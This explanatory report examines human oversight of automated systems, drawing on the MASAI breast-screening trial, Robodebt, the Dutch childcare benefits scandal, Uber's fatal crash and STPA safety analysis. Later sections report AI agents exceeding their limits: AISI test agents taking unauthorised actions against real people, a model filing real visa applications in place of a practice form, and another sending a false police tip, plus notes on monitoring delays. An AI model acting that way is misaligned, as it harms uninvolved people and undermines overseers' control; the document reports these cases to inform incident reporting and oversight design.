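| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

In the Swedish trial, screening found more cancers with little more than half the reading work and no more false alarms. Researchers outside Sweden have reported rises in detection of 17% and 18% in non-randomised studies.

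The rate of interval cancers, which indicates how many cancers screening missed, was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval fell just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI support did not increase missed cancers much, but it leaves open whether AI reduced them.

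With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates imply roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The radiologists would presumably have found some of the other 64 or so at the next screening, and a few might never have made anyone ill. The panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. If so, the next round of screening should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

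MASAI shows that radiologists with a good AI can outperform radiologists without one. People often cite it as proof that human oversight works, but no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial cannot show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected or how many errors they introduced. The researchers also did not secretly make the AI fail halfway through, as the heart-sound researchers did. Swedish radiologists might miss such a failure as often as the 48 physicians did.

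### Better than whom?

Much of the disagreement about human–AI teams comes from whether they are compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. By that second comparison, teams tended to do worse on decision tasks and had more to gain on creative tasks, such as writing a text. Teams also tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

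The newer studies fit that pattern. In the heart-sound study, physicians reached 81% accuracy when overseeing an AI that was 90% accurate alone, but they did far better than a faulty AI. The recruiters and bankers would mostly have earned more by deferring to the AI. The MASAI trial doesn't contradict the pattern, because it measured only the gain over people working alone.

AI systems now outperform people on many more tasks than they did in 2024. If the pattern from the experiments still holds, adding a human reviewer will reduce average accuracy on more tasks than it did then. This doesn't justify removing reviewers, because those averages were measured on working AI systems and don't show what happens when a system fails.

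### What the successes had

The Swedish radiologists' job was built around what the AI could do. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and the radiologists concentrated on those it ranked highest. The heart-sound physicians had to judge every case and also work out whether they could still trust their adviser. This division of labour is the clearest difference between the success and the failures, but it also means that any cancer the AI wrongly ranks as low-risk goes to the person least likely to expect it. Roughly 8 women in 1,000 in the AI group had cancer. Suppose the AI sends a tenth of mammograms to two readers and these contain four-fifths of the cancers. The two readers then see a cancer about once in 16 mammograms, which is enough to keep them alert, while the single reader of the rest sees one in about 560.

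Oversight also depends on whether people have information that the AI lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only the facts that the recruiters and bankers would also see, so the overseers could add only their own judgement. In the interviews, participants thought they added value by assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do. The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who did correct erroneous algorithmic advice. A plausible reason is that such experts know things about a family that are missing from the data.

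Feedback on whether their decisions were right probably helps overseers, but the evidence is indirect. A radiologist who calls back a healthy woman for tests learns of the mistake from the results, while missed cancers come to light months or years later. The recruiters and bankers said they lacked this kind of feedback. The table of agreements above shows how much easier it would be for overseers to spot a failing AI if they had the right answers, but none of these studies gave the answers to some overseers but not others.

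How rare errors are explains less about how well people catch them than one might expect. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes, and they still did well. The physicians in the heart-sound study faced errors in half of all cases and then in every case, and most did not report them. Rare errors are surely harder to catch than common ones, which makes the physicians' result more worrying.

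Time pressure is a rival explanation for the Polish decline, but nobody varied it in these studies. An editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope argues that the usual time pressures on clinicians are likely to compound errors from automation bias. That expectation is reasonable, but no trial yet supports it.

### From an afternoon to several years

Researchers have to make AI errors common to study them in a laboratory. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each participant reviews 50, only about 5% of participants will see even one error. Researchers therefore use much less reliable systems, and learn how people respond to an AI that fails often. They cannot observe how someone behaves after approving an AI's outputs for two years without finding an error. The MASAI breast-screening trial could study a rare outcome only because it enrolled more than 100,000 women.

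This could bias the results in either direction. Participants know that researchers are watching and may try harder than they would at the end of a working week. Neely therefore doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than the physicians. On the other hand, participants may oversee the tool less well than workers would, because they have little at stake, have not used it before, and have no colleagues to warn them that it has been behaving strangely.

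Experiments also guarantee that people use the AI, but real workplaces do not. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a primary care trial in which doctors who used the device as intended detected heart conditions faster and more often. The device's overall effect was limited because many doctors did not take it up or could not fit it into their work.

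Long trials avoid some of these problems, but newer AI is available by the time they report. The MASAI trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026. A hospital that buys a newer AI based on those results assumes that its radiologists will work as well with it as the trial's radiologists did with the older one.

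## What went wrong in real systems that had people in charge?

Experiments on oversight leave out many of the pressures that overseers face at work, such as a minister who wants savings or a company racing to launch a product. Official inquiries into real failures can examine these pressures, because investigators can demand documents and question witnesses. Three detailed inquiries covered welfare debts in Australia, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and a self-driving test car in Arizona. People were formally in charge of all three systems. The Dutch and American systems used machine learning, while the Australian one only did a calculation that a clerk could have done on paper.

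### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The department checked those reports against pay data from the tax office, as Information Age explains. But the tax data often covered a whole year, so the department used income averaging, which meant dividing the total evenly and treating the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

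An invented example shows how averaging income can create a false debt. A student earns A$1,600 in each of 13 fortnights. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she studies, earns nothing and claims a benefit, and she reports all of this correctly. Averaging spreads her A$20,800 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$800 in every one. If her benefit falls by half of any income above A$400 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed it. The department bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

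The method works only for people whose earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on Robodebt, pointed out in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch with the tax data as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that checking and left recipients to disprove the debt themselves. Some people needed payslips that were several years old, because the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, an Australian financial regulator.

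The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. That averages roughly A$4,300 each. The Robodebt Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

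The scheme began as a budget measure. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, wrote in a preface in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme, but was startled by how many other things had gone wrong. She found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and she found that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers looking for savings.

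Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. Tribunal members later rejected averaging in many individual cases. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

The commission made 57 recommendations, including setting up a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, The Standard reported. But Australia already had watchdogs, and the commission strongly criticised two of them, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's office, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

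### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare and can reclaim the money if it decides they were not entitled to it. It used a model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those that scored highest. Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, described it as self-learning and reported that these officials were not told why an application had scored high.

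NL Times (2020) reported that dual nationality was one ground for suspicion. An official who cannot see why she was given a file has no way to know that the parents' nationality was part of the reason. She can still look for mistakes in it, and she will often find some, because childcare benefits involve a lot of paperwork.

From 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share of the costs. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid. For example, a family that received €8,000 a year but paid only €1,800 of its own €2,000 share would have to repay 40 times its €200 shortfall if the authority reclaimed the whole benefit.

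Such a strict rule also makes a poor model look good. Suppose that 1% of families commit fraud and another 30% have made an innocent mistake. An official who treats both as fraud will "confirm" 31% of the files, even if the model picks them at random. Managers may then believe that the model is finding fraudsters, and a model trained on the confirmed cases will learn to flag families who struggle with forms.

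One couple among the more than 26,000 wrongly accused families had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters, both under 11, went into care. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), which describes their case, reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Some of those children might have gone into care anyway. Both totals reflect the whole fraud policy, so they do not measure the harm done by the model alone.

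A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 established what had happened, and a second examined how it could have happened. In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the second committee blamed politicians and the press for stirring up alarm about fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It also found that the cabinet and parliament had failed residents, that agencies such as the tax authority had acted unlawfully and that judges had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

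The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised €30,000 to each recognised victim. It later opened a public register of government algorithms and gave the data protection authority the job of coordinating their supervision. The 2024 committee still warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they viewed people's constitutional rights.

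Repairing the damage has also been difficult. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help over children in care, but only 30 had gained more visiting rights, and children had returned home in 23 cases. Sources told the newspaper NRC that about 20,000 parents had received compensation in error, NL Times (2026) reported. Officials had assumed that their records of letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received a letter. The ministry replied that it could not judge the figure without reassessing every file. If the figure is right, officials who had been far too suspicious of parents had become too trusting.

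### People as the last safeguard

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

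| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
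| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's self-driving system relied partly on machine learning, but several of its most dangerous features came from ordinary design decisions. Engineers made the system wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the operator during that second. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere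 with each other.

A rough calculation shows what the wait may have cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), about 22 metres from the point of impact. With immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s², its speed v at that point would have been given by

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 64, so v ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph.

The Uber car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked, it would have reached her about 0.4 seconds later, enough time for someone walking at a normal pace to cover nearly two feet. Police calculated that she needed another 2.1 feet to get clear. The 0.4-second estimate is a best case, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up.

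The operator's job was to watch the road, with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

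The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Uber had reason to know that operators' attention was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

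The safety researcher Carl Macrae asked why a company would work this way. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), he analysed 48 reports on the crash and sorted the sources of risk into five groups, which form his SOTEC framework.

| Source of risk | Example from Uber |
|---|---|
| Structural | A wrong classification prevented a correct prediction, which prevented early braking |
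| Organisational | Nobody had the dedicated job of managing safety |
| Technological | The software would not brake hard if a crash was unavoidable |
| Epistemic (what people know or fail to learn) | Serious near misses reportedly waited days for review |
| Cultural | Managers valued the number of miles driven, and staff could not halt the tests |

The framework is most useful for tracing how one source of risk leads to another. According to press reports that Macrae cites, the push for more test miles contributed to the decision to use one operator per car. Uber also aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and its new chief executive was considering closing the self-driving unit. In November 2017 managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and days later the company removed emergency braking to reduce sudden stops. A few days before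 the crash, a manager advised colleagues not to drive the cars more than necessary. But while even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can stop operations, Uber's staff had no authority to stop the tests.

Macrae calls the framework provisional. It is based on one crash, and some of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from news reports. Someone looking back at any fatal accident could probably find something to put in each of the five groups. To show that these features cause crashes, researchers would need to compare Uber with developers that had better records.

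Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it used two people per car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and Volvo's emergency braking. It also removed the one-second wait and set up a separate safety department. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but by late 2019 it still did not require companies to apply for approval based on a safety plan. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

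A person was again the last safeguard in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that a human reviewer outside the institute refused the most serious attempt. Investigators found no resulting harm, but the report says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The institute had deliberately disabled some safeguards for the test, and has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

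### Would repairing one part have been enough?

If risk is inherent in a system, fixing any single part should not remove it. The inquiries contain enough detail to apply this test to the three cases.

| System | Repair to one part | What would probably have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Use actual fortnightly pay | Ordinary errors in records |
| Dutch benefits | Remove nationality from the risk model | Ruinous demands over small mistakes |
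| Dutch benefits | Reclaim only the amount in error | Unfair selection, with smaller losses |
| Uber | Keep Volvo's emergency braking on | Immature software and a distracted operator |
| Uber | Make sure the operator watches the road | Immature software and no automatic backup |

Robodebt is weak evidence that risk is inherent in automated systems, because its false debts came from one method of calculation and would have disappeared if the department had stopped using it. Human checks would have caught many of these debts, but only by correcting a calculation that nobody should have relied on. The case is good evidence that an organisation can do enormous damage with simple software.

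The Dutch case is better evidence because the worst harm came from a discriminatory model and a harsh law together. A fairer model would have put different families through the same harsh process, and a gentler law would still have left a discriminatory model selecting families for investigation. However, a proportionate repayment rule alone would have prevented most of the financial ruin.

The Uber case shows that preventing one accident does not necessarily remove the risk. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate test on a closed course, the standard car could also avoid a dummy or slow down considerably. Either that braking or an attentive operator would probably have saved her life. But in the weeks before the crash,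 Uber's cars reportedly needed a human to take over every one to three miles. With either fix alone, the company would still have been running immature software on public roads with too few safeguards, and one of its cars might have killed another pedestrian.

### The case that people simply ignored the warnings

The opposing reading is that all this harm was avoidable, because officials and managers knew about the dangers and carried on. The Australian government had its lawyers' advice and the tribunal decisions. In 2017 a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote a memo saying that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but the authority did not act on it. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they routinely encountered, but its software had no provision for people crossing mid-block.

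These facts are strong evidence that the failures were not inevitable. Perrow excluded disasters caused by large, avoidable mistakes from his category of normal accidents, so he would probably not have counted Robodebt as one. The scheme as a whole was also not tightly coupled, since ministers had more than four years to stop it. Although the Uber operator had only seconds to act, her managers had months to put a second person back in the car.

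What happened to the warnings in these cases favours the inherent reading. In the Netherlands, parliament, the tax authority and the courts were supposed to check one another, but all of them worked in a political climate hostile to suspected fraudsters, so they failed together. In Australia, someone could successfully challenge a debt, and the department could still use the same method on everyone else. At Uber, the people who saw problems with the cars could not take them off the road. In any of these organisations, an extra reviewer without the power to stop the work would have made little difference.

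Both readings can be right. Particular people could have prevented these harms and should answer for failing to do so. The Australian government and Uber also discounted bad news while under pressure to save money or launch a product. Knowing about a danger is therefore not much of a safeguard unless someone has both the authority and a reason to act on it. That is a good reason to treat social and organisational dynamics as "first-order engineering concerns", as Kroll and colleagues recommend.

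Three notorious failures cannot show how often this happens. Investigators chose them because they went badly, and there is no similar inquiry into a benefits agency that received such a warning and fixed its software. But the cases are evidence against the strongest claim, that nobody can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Australia ended the false debts by abandoning averaging. Uber made its testing much safer, but by late 2019 it was driving on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where it would learn far less about ordinary traffic.

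The monitoring body that the Australian commission proposed would face the same problem that made the existing watchdogs ineffective. If it can only publish its concerns, a government that wants the savings can ignore them, as it ignored the tribunals. In 2016, the criticism was already public, and a power to suspend the scheme while someone checked a sample of its decisions would have been more useful. It could still have prevented most of the three years of false debts.

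## Which measures reduce risk that cannot be removed?

Someone with the power to suspend Robodebt would still have needed to know what to check and when to step in. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Leveson developed, to settle such questions before anything goes wrong. They work out who or what has to prevent each kind of harm, and whether that person or component has the information and power to do so. The analysis doesn't remove any risk by itself, but it can reveal gaps for other measures to fill.

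### The welfare office, taken apart

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides hazard analysis into four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system's control structure, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and identify how each could happen.

A loss is anything that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. For the imaginary welfare agency, claimants might name the loss of their income or home, and the treasury might name money paid to fraudsters. The two resulting hazards are that the agency withholds a payment from someone entitled to it, or pays someone who is not. The list leaves out "the caseworker makes a mistake" because Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the whole system. Their reason is that analysts who start from one faulty part tend to overlook other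 causes.

The analysts next turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the agency must not withhold a payment from an entitled person". They add a second constraint for when the first is broken, which requires the agency to discover the mistake and restore the payment within, say, two weeks. The rushed office cannot meet the second, because it learns of a mistake only when a claimant appeals.

A control structure is a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The same information fits in a table:

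| Controller | What it decides | Feedback it gets | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | How many files a caseworker must close each day | Files closed, successful appeals | How many refusals were wrong |
| Model | Which claims a caseworker examines | Caseworkers' past decisions | Whether those decisions were right |
| Caseworker | Whether a flagged payment stops | The flag and the file | What became of the people she refused |
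| Appeals panel | Whether a stopped payment resumes | Appeals | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |

The last column already lists things to fix, and the third step adds more. Thomas sorts unsafe control actions into four types, which analysts can apply to a manager's target as easily as to a caseworker's decision.

| Type | Caseworker's decision to stop a payment | Managers' daily target |
|---|---|---|
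| Not given | She leaves a fraudulent payment running | They set no upper limit on anyone's workload |
| Given wrongly | She stops an honest claimant's payment | They allow ten minutes for files that need thirty |
| Badly timed | She stops it before the claimant can reply | They relax the target months after mistakes start to rise |
| Wrong duration | She keeps it stopped after the claimant proves her case | They keep a target meant for a two-week backlog all year |

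In the fourth step, the analysts ask why a sensible person would do any of this. A caseworker who stops an honest claimant's payment may believe that flags are nearly always right, since she never hears otherwise. The missing payslip may be in another department's files. Her decision may also be right but have no effect, for example if she clears a flag on Friday after the software cancelled the transfer on Thursday. A training course would not fix any of these problems.

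Leveson and Thomas describe a university's flight simulator in Austria whose brake pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not show this, so pilots kept pressing harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but the best repair was to the software.

The feedback managers get is misleading too. When the careful office becomes a rushed one, its caseworkers refuse 150 honest claimants a month instead of 30, but the managers see successful appeals only double, from 15 to 30. If the managers had experts recheck 50 refused files, they would expect to find about 21 wrong refusals in the rushed office and six or seven in the careful one, assuming that caseworkers catch all 200 frauds in both.

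Dobbe condenses the theory into four conditions for controlling any system. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how it works. Dobbe finds that the Dutch benefits system fell short of these conditions because it used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, did not account for the effects of false accusations on families, and had no safeguards. If the designers had included families' finances and health in what they were trying to control, they might have seen the need for legal protection much earlier.

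Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. Leveson developed STPA and Thomas is a close colleague, so their assessment is not independent. Finding more scenarios also does not necessarily prevent more accidents. STPA gives no probabilities, so an agency that can afford only one repair needs other evidence to choose it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have identified different hazards from the same documents.

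Whoever runs the analysis also decides whose losses count. Dobbe warns that these methods can reinforce existing power relationships. If the treasury ran this analysis alone, it might list only one hazard, paying someone who is not entitled. The agency's safety document would then be thorough about that hazard but omit harms to claimants.

### Time to notice and a way to stop

Several of the repairs loosen coupling, which gives people time to catch one failure before it causes another. Dobbe cites three of Leveson's design principles for doing this. Operators should have more than one way to act, so that a single error cannot block them. They should be able to act in steps, with feedback after each. They should also be able to see and undo their errors before the consequences become unacceptable.

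The welfare agency could apply the last principle by giving claimants two weeks to reply before it stops a payment. Suppose the replies correct 90 of the rushed office's 150 monthly mistakes, and the agency meanwhile pays €400 to each of 200 fraudsters. The delay costs €80,000, or about €890 for each honest claimant spared, less whatever the agency recovers. It also creates a risk, because managers who know that claimants will catch mistakes may shorten the time per file again, as Rasmussen's account of drift suggests they will. The agency can watch for this by tracking the average minutes per file, which would fall before refusals rose.

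Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. If the agency first sends only 500 of its 10,000 monthly claims through the new process, the rushed version produces about six lasting wrongful refusals in the first month rather than 120. But a small first stage is much less likely to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 claims has only a 5% chance of appearing among 500, so a first stage with no visible faults can make managers too confident. The first stage also has to run at the workload staff will face later.

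Some decisions cannot be handled this way. An agency can repay a benefit with interest, but it cannot give back the years a child spent in care. Irreversible decisions need a stopping point, where nothing further happens until someone with authority agrees. Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents AI developers publish about their safety rules describe someone who can widen a model's use before an audit, but no one who can narrow it. They note that someone inside the companies may have that power, but outsiders cannot check.

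An intervention also has to come in time. Carlucci and colleagues found that delays in monitoring can make an otherwise sound intervention ineffective. If an AI agent changes something every ten seconds and its monitor raises an alarm after half an hour, the agent has already made 180 changes when the alarm sounds. Slowing the agent down may help more than hiring a more alert reviewer.

Stopping can also do harm. If payments freeze when the welfare agency shuts down its model, a fault that affected a few claimants harms all of them. The designers have to choose in advance what happens during a stop, and in this case payments should probably continue. Restarting too early is also dangerous. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary US guidance on the most advanced AI, includes verifying and strengthening containment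 before an agent resumes work.

No controlled trial compares AI systems with and without these measures. The support for them comes from engineering practice and from accidents such as Uber's. The one-second wait in that accident shows that a delay helps only if someone can act during it.

### Fewer connections

Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars kept ferries in Washington state from unloading. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a moving ferry. Every device worked as intended, but the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

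Nobody could have found this fault by testing the cars or the ferries separately. The number of pairs that might interact badly also grows quickly, from six among four connected systems to 28 among eight. Cutting the automatic links from the welfare office to the housing department and the tax office would remove many ways for a wrong flag to spread. Dobbe, following Leveson, adds that software makes such links dangerously easy to create, because its complexity is limited by what its designers can understand rather than by physical materials.

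Removing a link has drawbacks. The housing department would learn later about real fraud, and clerks who copied decisions by hand would make errors. A sensible compromise is to share information without triggering action automatically, so that the housing department sees the flag but must make its own decision before it cuts anyone's rent support. It conflicts slightly with Leveson's advice to give operators several ways to act, since every extra path is another connection. Designers have to judge each case, and the evidence that simpler systems fail less comes mostly from case studies.

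### Repair after the error

Appeals and compensation do nothing to prevent a wrong decision, but they can shorten the harm. Suppose that a successful appeal takes six months and that a wrongly refused claimant who never wins loses a year of payments. In the rushed office, 150 people are wrongly refused each month and 30 of them win. Their combined loss is

30 × 6 + 120 × 12 = 1,620 months of income.

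The agency could speed up appeals, or it could put reasons in its refusal letters so that half of the 150 win.

| Change | Months of income lost | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,620 | – |
| Appeals take two months | 1,500 | 120 |
| Letters give reasons | 1,350 | 270 |
| Both | 1,050 | 570 |

Giving people reasons reduces the loss more than speeding up appeals does, because most of the loss falls on people who never win. Making both changes reduces it by more than the sum of their separate effects, because a faster appeal prevents more loss when more people succeed.

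These figures are invented, and the real cases are less encouraging. Individual Australians won appeals against Robodebt, but the department kept using the same calculation. An appeals system can prolong a bad method by quietly compensating the people most likely to complain. One remedy is to suspend the method for everyone after a set number of appeals succeed for the same reason. The agency would then have a reason to settle strong cases before a ruling, so settlements must count too. Compensation can also go to people who aren't entitled to it, as reportedly happened in the Netherlands, but requiring stricter proof would delay payments to those who are.

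### Reporting the near miss

An appeal reveals an error only after somebody has suffered from it. Aviation also collects reports from people who witnessed near misses. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) presents aviation as a model for AI. The industry systematically gathers, investigates and shares reports, which people can file confidentially, with identifying details removed. Turri suggests a mandatory federal repository for AI incidents, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a register of AI systems that investigators could link to the reports.

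Turri presented these ideas at a NIST workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), lists questions the agency still has to work on, including how to share incident information, how to collect evidence, and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Aviation settled such questions long ago. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes similar gaps, including inconsistent definitions, late detection and response plans that exist only on paper.

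The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight of it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example. The AI company Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two months, none of which the government processed. The agencies' guidance also covers near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

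Reports are useful only if they are prompt and candid. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before the company knew about the tip, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have changed little, and better monitoring would have helped more.

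Candour is harder to arrange because, as Hoefer points out, a report that explains what engineers knew and which safeguards failed could also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Aviation's practice of removing names from reports may not work well for AI. It can hide one pilot among thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and anyone reading about those visa applications could guess which organisation was involved. Confidentiality works better inside an organisation, where a caseworker could report that she is closing files unread without her manager learning who wrote the report.

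Dobbe lists more ordinary reasons people do not report: the form is confusing, nothing happens afterwards, or they fear for themselves or a colleague. Following the safety writer Sidney Dekker, Dobbe recommends keeping reports separate from performance reviews, giving people a right of appeal, and including colleagues who know the work among those who judge the case. Protection from blame should not let a company escape liability for a harm by reporting it first, so the law might protect the report itself while leaving investigators free to find the same facts elsewhere.

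The number of reports is a poor measure of how well such a scheme works. If staff see 100 near misses one year and report ten, then see 60 the next and report 50, reports have risen fivefold even though the office has become safer. If a manager sets a target for fewer reports, staff will report less, whether or not safety improves. Public databases have the same problem. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a largely automated OECD tracker was adding about 330 incident reports a month, but that figure depends on what the tracker detects as well as on how many incidents occur. Aviation's safety record is the best argument for reporting, but aircraft and training improved over the same decades, and there is little evidence yet on what AI incident reporting prevents.

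### What an overseer needs

All of these measures depend at some point on a person who notices a problem and acts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* proposes four conditions that such a person must meet, and the rushed caseworker meets none of them.

| Condition | Meaning | In the rushed office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the risk | She can clear a flag but cannot suspend the model |
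| Epistemic access | She knows enough to see the risk and what would reduce it | She sees a flag without reasons |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is exhausted by her fortieth file |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Her target rewards closing files |

Sterz and her co-authors point out that philosophers usually require the first three for moral responsibility too. On this account, an agency that gives a caseworker no real power cannot fairly hold her responsible for the result. People seem to feel this too. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. This does not show that a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

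The conditions can conflict. Making reviewers justify their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to file a report only when they overrule the AI, they may let a bad output pass to avoid the paperwork. Requiring an equally long explanation when they agree would remove that incentive but take more time. Sterz and colleagues also warn about giving people two jobs. A recruiter who has to hire the strongest candidates and also check the AI for unfairness may find that the checking gets in the way of the hiring.

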